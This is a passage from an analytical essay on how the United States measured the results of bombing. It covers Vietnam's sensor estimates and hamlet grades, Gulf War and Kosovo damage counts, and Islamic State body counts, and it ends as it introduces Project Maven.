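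| Major General George Keegan, Seventh Air Force intelligence chief | 1968–69 | 85–90%, since he thought bombing could impede only 10–15% |

The estimates cover different periods and do not all measure the same thing. The Seventh Air Force, for example, counted supplies the enemy had to use up along the way as a success. Even so, the table gives no firm basis for saying whether the campaign stopped most of the supplies or very few. Thayer also pointed out that North Vietnam sent only about a twentieth of its imports down the trail, and that its forces did not need much to keep fighting. North Vietnam could make up for heavy losses by sending more. He thought the bombing had probably put a ceiling on the fighting in the South, but a "pretty high" one.

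Momyer took the lack of a major enemy attack in spring 1971 as proof that the bombing had worked, but Hanoi might have been holding back until the Americans had left. A Pentagon review group considered both explanations and could not choose between them.

On 30 March 1972, North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and heavy artillery. General Lucius Clay, the Air Force commander in the Pacific, asked how the sensors had missed so much equipment. One of his analysts, C. V. Sturdevant, replied that they covered only the known roads, and that much of the equipment had probably come by other routes. Colonel Herman Gilster, a wartime Air Force analyst, argued that North Vietnam may have invaded because the bombing was draining its stockpiles. Even if he was right, the bombing campaigns had changed only the timing of an attack they were supposed to prevent. By then the United States had spent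 just over two billion dollars on the sensor system and related aircraft and bombs, plus about 200 million a year to run it.

### How a hamlet got its grade

The second system, the Hamlet Evaluation System, began in 1967. At first an American adviser in each district gave every hamlet a letter grade, from A for very secure to E for very insecure. Two studies in 1968 found that the advisers' impressions did not always match conditions in the hamlets, so the US hired a consulting firm to design a more objective method.

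Dell and Querubin (2017) reconstructed the new version of the Hamlet Evaluation System in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*. From July 1969, advisers and their subordinates answered 169 questions about each hamlet's security, politics and economy, some monthly and some quarterly. They worked with South Vietnamese district and province chiefs, who visited hamlets and interviewed residents. Nobody collected answers for hamlets under Viet Cong control, which made up about 3 percent of the records.

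The computer sorted most of the questions into 19 groups, called submodels, and scored each group separately. It began by treating all five grades as equally likely, then used Bayes's rule, a formula for updating probabilities in the light of evidence, to revise them after every answer. Suppose a submodel contained only the question of whether the Viet Cong had attacked that month, and the answer was no. With invented figures, the calculation would look like this:

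| Grade | Points | Chance of "no attack" in such a hamlet | Probability of the grade after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 90% | 33% |
| B | 4 | 80% | 30% |
| C | 3 | 60% | 22% |
| D | 2 | 30% | 11% |
| E | 1 | 10% | 4% |

Weighting the points by the probabilities in the last column gives 3.78, which the computer rounded to 4, a B. It then combined the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, until one grade remained. When it combined two, it averaged them and rounded the result down. A hamlet with 4.7 on one submodel and 4.49 on another therefore got a 5 and a 4, which made a B. A hamlet with 4.7 and 4.5 got two 5s, which made an A.

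People estimated the actual probabilities. For one submodel, the designers sent military field officers a questionnaire asking for their estimates. The answers varied widely, so the designers dropped the most extreme ones and averaged the rest. The same question could have different probabilities in different submodels. The result looked precise but rested on many arbitrary choices, although large changes in a hamlet's grade did tend to follow real changes in its security.

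David Donovan, who watched advisers answer the questions during his tour in Vietnam, wrote in a memoir that they were overworked, rushed the job or handed it to subordinates, and inflated their answers over time to show progress. Dell and Querubin accept that haste was probably common but doubt that advisers generally inflated their answers, because the average score tended to fall during the years they studied. Daddis blames more senior officials for relying on summary statistics without asking what the figures implied about policy.

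The grades also affected where bombs fell. When Air Force planners scheduled the week's bombing, they considered hamlet security along with enemy movements, the position of friendly troops and other factors. Most air attacks in South Vietnam were planned in advance, and more than half did not respond to current intelligence. In 1968, as the air war accelerated, commanders also cut back the detailed questions planners had to answer before assigning a flight, which left them with less other information and meant that a hamlet's letter grade could be the deciding factor.

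### Bombing on either side of a rounding line

It is hard to tell from ordinary records whether bombing made hamlets safer, because planners tended to bomb places where the Viet Cong were strong or growing stronger. Bombed hamlets would look worse than others even if the bombing helped. Dell and Querubin got around this problem by using the rounding, which could give different grades to two hamlets with nearly identical answers. If planners then bombed one more than the other, the difference was close to random, as in an experiment.

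The computer had never saved the unrounded scores, so the two economists had to recalculate them. They found the advisers' answers on magnetic tapes in the US National Archives, which had survived because someone subpoenaed them during a lawsuit involving IBM. The probability tables were among uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair, an army post in Washington. With both, the economists could reproduce every rounded score and measure how far each hamlet had been from the nearest rounding threshold. Their main sample contains about 12,200 hamlets in some 2,260 villages, and each hamlet enters once, in the first quarter when it came close to a threshold.

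They first checked that the grade affected the bombing. In the next quarter, the share of months with air or artillery strikes near populated areas was about 5 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a line between grades than for those just above it, compared with an average of 28 percent. The gap was widest at the bottom of the scale, where the weakest D hamlets had about a 55 percent chance of a strike in a given month and the strongest E hamlets nearly 75 percent. There was no visible gap between C and D.

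They then checked whether anything other than bombing separated the two groups. Before the scores came out, the hamlets had been similar in bombing, Viet Cong attacks and most other respects. Planners did not send more ground troops, naval forces or development teams to the lower-graded hamlets in the following quarter. The most convincing check came from 1969, when the computer calculated scores in a trial run but nobody sent them to planners. Falling below a line had no effect on bombing that year.

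Finally, they compared what happened from then until the American withdrawal. The table shows the estimated effect of the average amount of bombing compared with none.

| Outcome | Average across the sample | Estimated effect of bombing |
|---|---|---|
| The village has an active Viet Cong guerrilla squad | 38% | +27 points |
| The Viet Cong's political organisation is active | 25% | +25 points |
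| The Viet Cong attack local forces, officials or civilians in a given month | 16% | +9 points |
| The local government systematically collects taxes | 70% | −25 points |

Bombing also reduced access to primary schools and membership of non-communist organisations, which worked against the stated aim of a South Vietnamese state that could survive on its own. Bombing made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next score, and the lower score made further bombing more likely.

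The direction of these effects is better established than their size. Falling below a line raised bombing over the rest of the war by only about 4 points, and the estimates scale that difference up roughly sixfold, to the average level of bombing. For the guerrilla squads, the margin of error runs from about 5 points to nearly 50. Taken literally, the figure for the political organisation implies that it would hardly have existed in unbombed hamlets, which is hard to believe.

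Most of the outcomes also come from the same questionnaire as the scores. Advisers might have reported less Viet Cong activity after a strike to show that bombing worked, or more to justify the next one. Dell and Querubin therefore checked other records. American troops later launched more attacks near the bombed hamlets, which is consistent with worse security there. In surveys by Vietnamese interviewers, people in hamlets just below a line reported more Viet Cong terrorism. South Vietnamese officials kept filling in the questionnaire for a year after the Americans left, and the effects in that year were not detectably different from the earlier ones.

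The results apply to hamlets where the grade affected whether they were bombed. Planners with good intelligence about an important target would have bombed it whatever its grade, so the study does not measure the effects of those strikes. Dell and Querubin say their estimates apply to air wars in which bombing outpaces the intelligence behind it, which is also a risk when software lengthens a target list. Bombardment may have different effects elsewhere. Dell and Querubin cite Lyall's 2009 study of Chechnya, which found that insurgent attacks fell in villages that had been shelled.

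The flaws in the grades did not ruin the study. An adviser could inflate his district's scores, but he could not aim for 4.5 rather than 4.49, because the probabilities were secret and only the computer could calculate the score. His errors therefore affected hamlets on both sides of the threshold alike. The study needed a complete record of the answers and the rules for turning them into grades. If only the printed grades had survived, Dell and Querubin could have compared B hamlets with C hamlets, but these differed in much more than how often they were bombed.

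## Iraq in 1991 and Kosovo in 1999: what precision bombing destroyed

Pilots who hunted trucks at night on the Ho Chi Minh Trail often had to guess whether a fire on the ground was a truck. By 1991 American aircraft could guide bombs by laser and film them as they fell, so commanders had much better evidence of where their bombs landed. They still disagreed with their own intelligence agencies about what the bombs had destroyed.

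Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The United States and its allies began bombing on 17 January 1991 to force Iraq out, and sent in ground troops 38 days later. The ground war lasted 100 hours. Planners also set aims for the air campaign itself, such as destroying Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes and the Republican Guard, the best-equipped part of its army.

### Stealth bombers and "one target, one bomb"

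The fullest check on the claims made for the new weapons is *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. GAO combined a history of the strikes, compiled by an Air Force research group called the Gulf War Air Power Survey, with wartime phase 3 damage assessments from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). It counted a target as a success if the last assessment found no need to attack it again. Just over half the assessed targets met this standard. But DIA had assessed only 357 of the 862 strategic targets in the strike history, and nobody knows whether the rest fared as well.

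The best-known claim concerned the F-117 stealth aircraft. The Pentagon told Congress that 1,634 of the 2,040 bombs dropped by F-117s, or 80 percent, had hit their targets. GAO went through the F-117 wing's own database, which listed 1,677 hits, and found that 535 of them either lacked supporting video or conflicted with other entries. In 96 cases there was no video. In 69 the tape was poor or did not show the impact, and in 49 an analyst had added a contradictory remark, such as that the bomb was a dud or had hit the wrong bunker. For 360 hits the database recorded how far the bomb had missed, in one case by about 540 feet.

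Many of these were probably still useful hits. Half of the recorded distances were under about five metres, and a large bomb that lands that close to a radar will usually wreck it. For this reason, the wing had changed its definition of a hit. In peacetime training, it treated a bomb more than three feet off as a gross error and a drop without video as a miss. During the war, it counted a hit if its officers thought the bomb had probably hurt the enemy, even if it had struck a neighbouring bunker. GAO gave a range for the hit rate, from 55 percent if none of the doubtful hits counted to 80 percent if all of them did.

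Planners also need to know how often an aircraft will drop its bombs. The F-117 wing planned 2,271 strikes, and in 569 of them the pilot dropped nothing, mostly because of bad weather. Pilots therefore dropped bombs on 75 percent of planned strikes, and a planned strike had between a 41 percent (0.75 × 0.55) and a 60 percent (0.75 × 0.80) chance of hitting its target.

The Pentagon accepted in its reply that GAO had corrected "exaggerated information". It added that two out of every five bombs delivered had been on target, which it called a quantum leap in accuracy. This understated the aircraft's accuracy, because the 41 percent was a share of all planned strikes, including those on which the pilot never dropped a bomb. At least 55 percent of the bombs that pilots did drop hit their targets.

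Texas Instruments, which made the guidance system for the most advanced laser-guided bombs, advertised it with the phrase "one target, one bomb", and Pentagon officials adopted the slogan. GAO selected 20 targets with a single aimpoint each, such as a bridge or a bunker, and counted how many of these bombs aircraft had dropped on them. Each target received between two and ten bombs, with an average of four. The Pentagon objected that these were mostly hardened shelters, bunkers and bridges, which typically need more than one bomb even when the first hits directly. GAO agreed and took this as a reason to reject the slogan.

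The sample shows how many bombs planners sent, which may be more than the targets needed. At Tallil airfield, at least seven laser-guided bombs hit one bunker, although aircraft video showed that the third and fourth had done enough damage. The planners did not have that information or did not use it, so crews dropped three more bombs in two unnecessary attacks. Even so, GAO found that crews needed far fewer attempts against small targets with laser-guided bombs than with unguided ones.

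The Pentagon also reported a 98 percent success rate for Tomahawk cruise missiles, but this was the share that launched properly. In April 1992, people who had seen the classified data told reporters that the missiles had hit their intended targets slightly more than half the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gulf War's Workhorse Weapons Lose Accuracy Points in Analysis*. The Navy had called 85 percent of them successful, and it told the newspaper that a missile could be successful without hitting its target.

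Defenders of the new weapons thought GAO had been unfair. *GAO Launches a Dud*, a 1996 editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, said it was hard to imagine worse military advice than the published summary of the evaluation. The Spokesman-Review reported the argument of a Pentagon official named Frostic that commanders had sent the complex weapons against the toughest defences, which made comparison with older ones impossible. This objection is reasonable, and resembles the problem with comparing bombed and unbombed hamlets in Vietnam. GAO partly answered it by looking at targets that both the F-117 and the older F-111F had attacked with the same bombs, and found that the F-111F had the higher reported success rate. But GAO conceded that the records were too limited for a full comparison, and that the performance of the new weapons may well have been unprecedented.

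Accurate bombs could not destroy targets that planners did not know about. The campaign's highest success rate, 76 percent, was against known nuclear, biological and chemical sites. After the war, United Nations inspectors found so many other nuclear facilities that the ones aircraft had attacked made up less than 15 percent of the total. The bombing had left Iraq's nuclear programme virtually intact. GAO noted that it still helped indirectly, because Iraq's defeat led Saddam Hussein to accept the inspectors.

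### The hunt for mobile Scuds

Iraq fired 88 Soviet-designed Scud ballistic missiles during the war, many at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Some launchers were mobile, and a crew could drive five miles within ten minutes of firing, which left pilots about 78 square miles to search, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*. Washington badly wanted to keep Israel out of the war, so commanders diverted aircraft from other targets. Aircraft flew 2,493 missions against Scud targets, according to the magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*.

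Aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers, and special forces on the ground reported about 20 more. The Gulf War Air Power Survey could not confirm that either group had destroyed any. It called the hunt for launchers "the most frustrating and least satisfactory aspect of the air campaign", in a passage that the blogger secretaryrofdefenserock quotes in *Square Peg in a Round Hole*.

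The crews had advantages they might not have in another war. Iraqi fighters hardly opposed them, and at night every launch lit up the sky. Controllers sent F-15s to the site of a fresh launch 42 times, but the crews found something to attack only eight times. UN inspectors later found that many of the supposed launchers had been fuel trucks or similar vehicles. On video, a burning fuel truck would look convincingly like a launcher. Iraq had also set out decoys, and it operated its launchers in areas with heavy traffic, so a pilot could hit the wrong lorry even without a decoy.

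No kills were confirmed, and the inspectors found no hard evidence of destroyed launchers on the ground, so the aircrews' total is unlikely to have been close to right. Some launchers may still have been destroyed, since Iraqi crews could hide or remove damaged ones.

The hunt might still have reduced launches by frightening the crews. Iraq fired about five Scuds a day in the first ten days, then about one a day until the last week, when the rate rose to three. The Pentagon and the Survey credited the hunt with the drop. GAO doubted this, because daily launches early in the war ranged from none to 14, with no consistent relation to the number of missions flown that day. This is a weak test, since a crew that fears aircraft may stay hidden on quiet days too. But the late rise suggests that Iraq had kept missiles in reserve, which could also explain the drop. Analysts had the same difficulty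 in 2026 when they tried to judge from launch rates how many of Iran's launchers had survived.

Israel stayed out of the war. The hunt for launchers may have helped persuade its government to do so, whether or not the hunt destroyed any.

### Counting tanks in the desert

The plan for the ground war required bombing to halve the effectiveness of Iraqi forces in and around Kuwait before the attack, so the decision on when to start depended partly on how many tanks had been destroyed. CENTCOM's count relied heavily on pilots' reports. Analysts came to discount these reports, crediting one tank for every three that pilots of A-10 ground-attack aircraft claimed. CIA analysts, working from satellite photographs, could confirm far fewer kills than CENTCOM reported, and the CIA told the White House this shortly before the ground attack. President George H. W. Bush's advisers sided with the commanders.

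Pilot reports and satellite images were both unreliable ways to count destroyed tanks. Two pilots could claim the same tank, or one could mistake a wreck for a working vehicle. Satellite images could miss a tank whose inside a guided weapon had burned out, because the hole could be too small to see.

After the war, the CIA used aerial photographs to study 12 Iraqi divisions with 2,665 tanks. It credited aircraft with destroying 1,135 of them, or 43 percent, before the ground attack. This was probably too high, because the analysts counted every tank that had not moved during the air campaign as destroyed, including any that had broken down or been abandoned. An Army team inspected 163 tanks left behind in the war zone and found that 78 were intact or had been blown up by the Iraqis themselves. The other 85 had taken 145 hits, of which only 28 came from the air. But the team examined whatever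 tanks it could find, so its sample may not represent the rest.

These figures suggest that the bombing fell short of the planners' goal, at least as measured by tanks, yet the Iraqi army collapsed within four days. A count of tanks could not measure morale or desertion. Prisoners described soldiers who were worn out after eight years of war with Iran and thought the invasion of Kuwait was unjust. Many had deserted before the bombing began, and many more left once it did.

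The count mattered more for the aim of destroying the Republican Guard. Aircraft had destroyed on average 48 percent of the tanks in the nine regular divisions that the CIA studied, but only 21 percent in the three Republican Guard divisions, because commanders had concentrated strikes on the troops nearest the front. A single percentage for the whole army would not have shown this difference. Many of the Guard's tanks escaped across the Euphrates before the ceasefire.

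### Five counts of the armour in Kosovo

In 1999 NATO went to war over Kosovo, a mostly ethnic Albanian province of Serbia. Serbia was then the larger part of Yugoslavia, and forces under the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milosevic, were fighting an Albanian guerrilla movement in Kosovo and driving civilians from their homes. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days from 24 March. It wanted the violence to end, Yugoslav forces to leave, an international force to move in and the refugees to return.

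Pilots over Kosovo in 1999 had a harder job than those over Iraq in 1991. Iraqi tanks had mostly sat in the open desert, whereas Yugoslav crews hid theirs under trees and in villages. The weather was good overall on only 21 of the campaign's 78 days. Pilots also usually stayed above 10,000 feet to avoid anti-aircraft fire.

On 10 June 1999 the Pentagon showed reporters a chart listing about 120 tanks, 220 armoured personnel carriers and 450 artillery pieces and mortars. *Disjointed War* (RAND, 2002) points out that the chart did not specify whether these had been destroyed, damaged or merely attacked. William Cohen, the defence secretary, used the word "destroying". Six days later the Serb general Nebojsa Pavkovic claimed to have lost only 13 tanks, six carriers and 27 guns, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

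General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander in Europe, ordered a review. A team visited 429 places that pilots had named in their reports, and NATO published the results in September. The Independent gave the breakdown for the 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns:

- 26 had left a destroyed vehicle that the team found.
- 67 had support from more than one source.
- 19 were duplicate reports of other strikes.
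- 60 were impossible to confirm.
- 9 had hit decoys.

NATO added the first two groups together and reported 93. In May 2000 *Newsweek* published lower figures, based on data from experts who had studied the weapons' effects on the ground, and accused the Air Force of suppressing them. The Air Force denied this, and its defenders set out their case in *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

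| Count | Tanks | Armoured carriers | Artillery and mortars | What it recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 | Unclear; Cohen said destroyed |
| Pavkovic, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 | Losses that the Serb side admitted |
| NATO review, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 | Strikes with at least two supporting sources |
| *Newsweek*, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 | Wrecks on the ground |
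| Yugoslav arms control returns, 1999 to 2000 | 9 | 20 | 15 | Net fall in the whole army's declared stock |

The Pentagon and NATO tank figures include self-propelled guns, which may explain part of the gap between NATO's 26 wrecks and *Newsweek*'s 14.

NATO's review required two sources to agree that an aircraft had dropped a weapon on what appeared to be a valid target. The sources could be the pilot's report and the cockpit video, which came from the same aircraft and could share the same mistake. A strike could also meet this requirement without destroying anything.

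NATO said there were few wrecks because Yugoslav troops had quickly removed damaged vehicles, but the weapons experts found no drag marks. The RAND researchers also thought large-scale removal unlikely, because the army had few heavy transporters and would have had to expose them to air attack to save scrap. They concluded that few vehicles had been destroyed beyond repair, though others might have had damage that crews could fix on the spot.

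The arms control returns are weaker evidence than they look, because Yugoslavia filled them in and an army's stock can change for reasons other than combat. But they roughly agree with Pavkovic's tank figure and with the number of wrecks that a mostly American team found. Pavkovic wanted a low number and the Americans had no reason to, so their agreement makes the figure more credible.

Counts of the equipment that left Kosovo do not settle how much NATO destroyed. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Echoes From Allied Force*, the Pentagon thought it had destroyed 41 percent of the tanks, 33 percent of the carriers and 50 percent of the guns and mortars, which would have left about 1,080 pieces. Arms Control Association's *Serbs Withdraw; KLA to Disarm* reported that Cohen said on 21 June that Serb forces had left with nearly 800 tanks, carriers and artillery batteries. His figure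 is more likely to be lower because NATO had overestimated how much was there to begin with, observers missed some of what left, or a "battery" covered several guns than because NATO had destroyed more than it claimed.

### What one pilot found when he went back

Phil Haun flew 28 missions over Kosovo in an A-10, and in 2010 he visited six places he had bombed. *Attacking Fielded Forces* (Haun, 2019) describes one strike that villagers confirmed in detail. He had hit a self-propelled gun, which blew up and burned until nothing was left to remove. The villagers said that either the Serbs or NATO's peacekeepers later towed away other damaged vehicles nearby. Their account supports NATO's argument about missing wrecks, at least for that village.

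Another strike had gone wrong. On 12 May 1999 Haun saw a long metal building with muddy tracks leading to it from freshly dug earth banks, in a village where intelligence had reported tanks. The day before, other pilots had attacked a building where a drone had detected hidden military vehicles, and yellowish-green smoke had come out. Haun got permission, bombed the building and saw the same smoke. For over a decade he believed he had destroyed Serbian armour. The owner's family told him Serbian troops had kept tanks there but had left the day before the strike, and the family had then moved in a tractor, a car and 60 sheep.

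Every clue had been accurate but a day out of date. The case also shows how honest pilots can produce false totals. Haun had no reason to doubt his report, and video would have shown a direct hit on the right building.

Decoys caused further errors. The Independent reported that Serb troops made dummy tanks from black logs on old lorry wheels, and built a fake bridge from plastic sheeting 300 metres from a real one. The review identified nine decoys among the reported tank strikes, but a bomb may leave little of a wooden tank, so some of the 60 unconfirmed strikes may also have hit decoys. Haun argues that when targets are scarce and bombs plentiful, wasting some bombs on decoys is better than letting a real tank escape.

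He also argues that the number of destroyed tanks was the wrong thing to measure. Crews who fear aircraft hide their tanks and lose few of them, so a low count may mean the bombing is working, while a high count may mean the enemy is determined enough to accept the losses. Clark made a similar point in September 1999, saying that NATO had kept the heavy equipment hidden and ineffective. But hiding the tanks did not protect the Albanians. Haun watched Serbian troops drive from village to village in civilian cars, which NATO's rules barred him from attacking. The number of Yugoslav ground troops in Kosovo more than tripled during the bombing, and they drove out hundreds of thousands of people.

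### Why Serbia yielded

On 2 June 1999 two envoys, the Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari and the former Russian prime minister Viktor Chernomyrdin, presented terms to Milosevic in Belgrade and told him they had not come to negotiate. Yugoslavia accepted the next day. Its forces left Kosovo, a NATO-led force moved in and most of the refugees went home. NATO had failed to stop the expulsions, but it got the withdrawal and the return it had demanded.

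NATO would have got its terms whether it had destroyed 93 tanks or 14, so the faulty count does not show that the campaign failed. The outcome does not show that the count was right either, but Clark conflated the two when he presented the September figures. "We destroyed, we struck enough," he said, according to CBS News. "The conflict ended on NATO terms."

Analysts disagree about why Milosevic surrendered, but their main explanations do not depend on how many tanks he lost. The historian John Keegan wrote that the surrender proved that air power alone could win a war. The US Air Force Materiel Command's own history, *Operation Allied Force* (2019), quotes and questions this claim. Stephen Hosmer of RAND thought the main military pressure was the prospect of heavier bombing of Serbia's infrastructure. This fits the timing, because NATO strikes between 24 and 26 May had cut off electricity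 to most of Serbia for days. His colleague Benjamin Lambeth also considered the bombing crucial, but gave more weight to the growing signs of a land invasion.

In *Winning Ugly*, Ivo Daalder and Michael O'Hanlon doubted that NATO could have won without the threat of a ground war. NATO already had troops in Macedonia and Albania, and press reports of a possible invasion were increasing in late May. But the alliance had not authorised formal planning for an invasion, and Germany's chancellor openly opposed one, though Milosevic may not have known how divided NATO was.

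Russia may have mattered as much. It was the only major power that might have sided with Yugoslavia, and Milosevic could see that it would not when Chernomyrdin arrived with NATO's terms. Haun thinks Milosevic wanted above all to stay in power, and gave in because of Russian pressure and the threat that continued bombing posed to the economy.

The power cuts, the invasion reports and the Russian change of position all came within about two weeks, so the dates cannot separate their effects on Milosevic's decision. The RAND researchers thought the role of the invasion threat would probably never be known. NATO's staff should have tracked the damage to Serbia's economy and its leaders' reactions to it if Hosmer was right, or signs that Belgrade expected an invasion if Daalder and O'Hanlon were right. Under either explanation, they could not have learned from a better count of tanks how close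 Milosevic was to giving in.

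## Islamic State and Somalia: strength estimates and the first use of Project Maven

American commanders went back to counting people when they fought Islamic State. The group grew out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, captured the city of Mosul in June 2014 and declared a caliphate, a state under Islamic rule, across parts of Iraq and Syria. That September President Barack Obama promised to "degrade and ultimately destroy" it. A US-led coalition bombed the group in Operation Inherent Resolve, while Iraqi, Kurdish and Syrian forces did most of the ground fighting. Obama did not specify what destroying the group would look like, and reporters kept asking for numbers.

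### Killed, remaining and recruited

On 11 September 2014 the CIA announced that Islamic State could muster between 20,000 and 31,500 fighters, up from an earlier estimate of 10,000. A spokesman attributed the increase to stronger recruitment since June, more battlefield activity and additional intelligence, according to DW's *CIA triples estimate of 'IS' militants* (2014). Like MACV's 1966 total for communist forces in Vietnam, the new figure therefore combined recent recruits with existing fighters whom analysts had only just discovered.

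Some outsiders thought the figure was much too low. Long War Journal (2015) argued that the group must have more than 50,000 fighters, because it was fighting two governments and many militias at once, in an area the size of a large American state. The Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, a monitoring group, estimated that it had perhaps 100,000.

The Pentagon was reluctant at first to say how many Islamic State fighters the coalition had killed. In January 2015 its press secretary, Rear Admiral John Kirby, called the number "simply not a relevant figure". Sixteen days later a US official said it was 6,000. Chuck Hagel, the defence secretary and a Vietnam veteran, would confirm only "thousands". Defense One's *How Many ISIS Fighters Has the US Actually Killed?* (2015) reports that Hagel accepted the number as one measure of progress, but said he had been in a war with body counts every day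 and "we lost that war".

Officials went on publishing totals anyway. *Reviewing the Pentagon's ISIS Body Counts*, by Micah Zenko of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, lists eight between March 2015 and August 2016. The total rose from 8,500 to about 25,500 in the first thirteen months, or roughly 1,300 a month. It then jumped to 45,000 in four months, or nearly 5,000 a month, which Zenko considered improbable.

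The 45,000 figure came from Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, who commanded the coalition. According to the Department of War's *OIR Campaign Reached Turning Point in Ramadi, Commander Says*, he added 25,000 killed in his 11 months in charge to 20,000 killed before he arrived. But officials had added only five or six thousand to the total during the first seven of those months, so most of the 25,000 must have been added in the last four. Heavier bombing does not explain this jump very well, because the coalition dropped 28,714 bombs and missiles in 2015 and, by MacFarland's figure, just over 30,000 in the year to August 2016. Fiercer fighting on the ground may have killed more people per bomb, or the staff may have changed how it counted.

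Estimates of how many fighters remained moved quite differently.

| Date | Fighters killed so far (US claims) | Fighters remaining (official estimates) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | – | 20,000–31,500 |
| January 2016 | About 25,500 | 30,000 |
| August 2016 | 45,000 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Second half of 2017 | 60,000–70,000 | About 1,000 |
| Mid-2018 | – | 29,500–31,100 |

In January 2016, the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Many Bombs Did the United States Drop in 2015?* summarized the estimates as "30,000 – 25,000 = 30,000", meaning that 25,000 fighters had been reported killed but the group's estimated strength was still 30,000. By August, MacFarland was saying that the group had more difficulty replacing its losses, according to AFP's *45,000 IS fighters killed in past two years* (2016). General Raymond Thomas, the head of US Special Operations Command, claimed 60,000 to 70,000 dead,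 according to Air Force Times (2019). In December 2017, the coalition's spokesman estimated that the group had about 1,000 fighters. The Soufan Center's *The Challenging Math of Islamic State Fighters* (2018) compares this with the Defense Department's figure of about 30,000 the following summer.

A group's final strength equals its starting strength plus recruits, minus fighters killed, captured or gone home. The table below uses this to calculate how many recruits Islamic State would have needed to have 30,000 fighters in mid-2018. It uses the middle of Thomas's range for deaths and leaves out captures, desertions and deaths after July 2017. Including those losses would raise the number of recruits needed.

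| Fighters in September 2014 | Killed | Recruits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (CIA, low end) | 65,000 | 75,000 |
| 31,500 (CIA, high end) | 65,000 | 63,500 |
| 50,000 (Long War Journal) | 65,000 | 45,000 |
| 100,000 (Syrian Observatory) | 65,000 | None |
| 31,500 | 32,500 (half the claim) | 31,000 |

If both the CIA's estimate and the kill claims were right, the group recruited nearly 1,400 people a month for almost four years. It may have done so early on, when it ruled millions of people and could conscript them, but that rate is much less plausible for 2017 and 2018, when it was losing its last towns. If the Syrian Observatory's 2014 estimate was right instead, the kill claims could be correct even if the group recruited no one. We can't tell from the public figures which of these numbers was wrong.

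Recruitment cannot explain the rise in the estimate from 1,000 to about 30,000. The coalition's spokesman may have counted only men still fighting in the open, while the later paper included those who had gone underground. The Lead Inspector General (2018), an office that reports to Congress on overseas operations, described the fighters left in Iraq as organised in small cells. It put them at 15,500 to 17,100, with roughly 14,000 more in Syria, and warned that estimates varied sharply between sources and over time. Coalition officials had "low confidence" in these figures. Small Wars Journal reported that General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also doubted them and said the group was certainly not as strong as at its peak. A year later the official estimate was 14,000 to 18,000 "members", a word that may cover more people than "fighters" does. According to Deccan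 Chronicle's *IS has up to 18,000 terrorists in Iraq, Syria*, the coalition based this estimate on open-source data.

Mismatched definitions can also distort the calculation in the other direction. If the coalition counted drivers, guards and conscripted teenagers among the dead but only trained fighters among the living, it was subtracting people it had never included in its strength estimate, as MACV did with the Viet Cong militias. Some of the dead may not have belonged to the group. In January 2016 officials said the bombing had killed 25,000 fighters and "likely" six civilians. Counting a dead civilian as a fighter would have raised the first figure and lowered the second.

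Estimating enemy deaths from the air is hard even when the enemy is a regular army. Michael Eisenstadt, who worked on the Gulf War Air Power Survey, told Air Force Times that some estimates of Iraqi soldiers killed in 1991 were as high as 100,000, while the survey's estimate was about 20,000. He suggested that one source of error was counting a full crew as dead for each destroyed vehicle, when most Iraqi crews slept outside their vehicles.

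The last battle, at Baghouz in eastern Syria, gave a rare chance to check a strength estimate against a count of casualties and surrenders. For months before the assault, coalition officials estimated that Islamic State had 1,000 to 2,000 fighters in total. By 17 March 2019 the Syrian Democratic Forces, the coalition's Kurdish-led allies, reported that about 1,300 fighters had been killed or wounded and that more than 29,000 fighters and relatives had surrendered. Nobody published how many of the 29,000 were fighters. Even if only one in ten was a fighter, the group had about 4,200 fighters, more than twice the top of the estimate. The coalition said it would defer to its allies' count.

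### Complaints inside Central Command

In 2015 intelligence analysts at CENTCOM, which oversaw the war, complained to the Pentagon's inspector general that senior officers were changing the analysts' reports to make the campaign look more successful. According to press reports, more than 50 analysts supported the complaint. It was similar to Sam Adams's charge against MACV, though it mostly concerned written assessments of how the war was going, not a ceiling on enemy numbers.

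The inspector general reported in early 2017 that he had not substantiated the most serious allegation, that officials had falsified intelligence. He also found no proof that they had deliberately distorted it to give a more optimistic picture, though many analysts believed they had, and he criticised how the analysts' superiors had managed them. But a report that House Republicans were preparing in 2018 accused CENTCOM of overstating the campaign's success, according to The Media Line's *New reports suggests terror group recovering in Iraq and Syria*.

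The two conclusions are compatible. A report can be too optimistic without anyone having lied, for instance if editors require more evidence for pessimistic assessments than for optimistic ones. The inspector general was investigating misconduct, so he had to ask what officials had intended. Someone using the reports to judge the war would instead want to know how often they were right.

### What the coalition achieved

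Baghouz fell a few days after the count of 17 March, and Islamic State no longer governed any territory in Iraq or Syria. Outsiders could check the end of its territorial control better than any other part of the campaign, because people there know who runs a town. MacFarland's territorial figures from August 2016 had been a better guide than his body count. He said the group had lost nearly half of its territory in Iraq and a fifth in Syria, and it later lost the rest.

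The coalition did not destroy the group, however. MacFarland had warned in the same news conference that Islamic State would probably turn into an insurgency. In the first five months of 2018 civilian casualties in Iraq were 76 percent lower than a year earlier, but between April and June insurgent attacks in Kirkuk province rose 38 percent from the previous quarter. In the summer after Baghouz, the Lead Inspector General's *OIR in Brief* (2019) reported that the group had consolidated its insurgency in Iraq and resurged in Syria, and that Iraq lacked the forces to hold the areas it had cleared. These reports describe the situation better than any estimate of the number of fighters, whether 14,000 or 30,000, because a count of fighters does not measure how safe villages are at night.

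### Project Maven and the strike at Barisha

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017, when American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. The project's first job was to help analysts with footage from the war against Islamic State, using computer vision software to find and label objects such as people and trucks. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after protests over its role, and Palantir replaced it. The Maven Smart System, which the US military used against Iran in 2026, grew out of the same programme.

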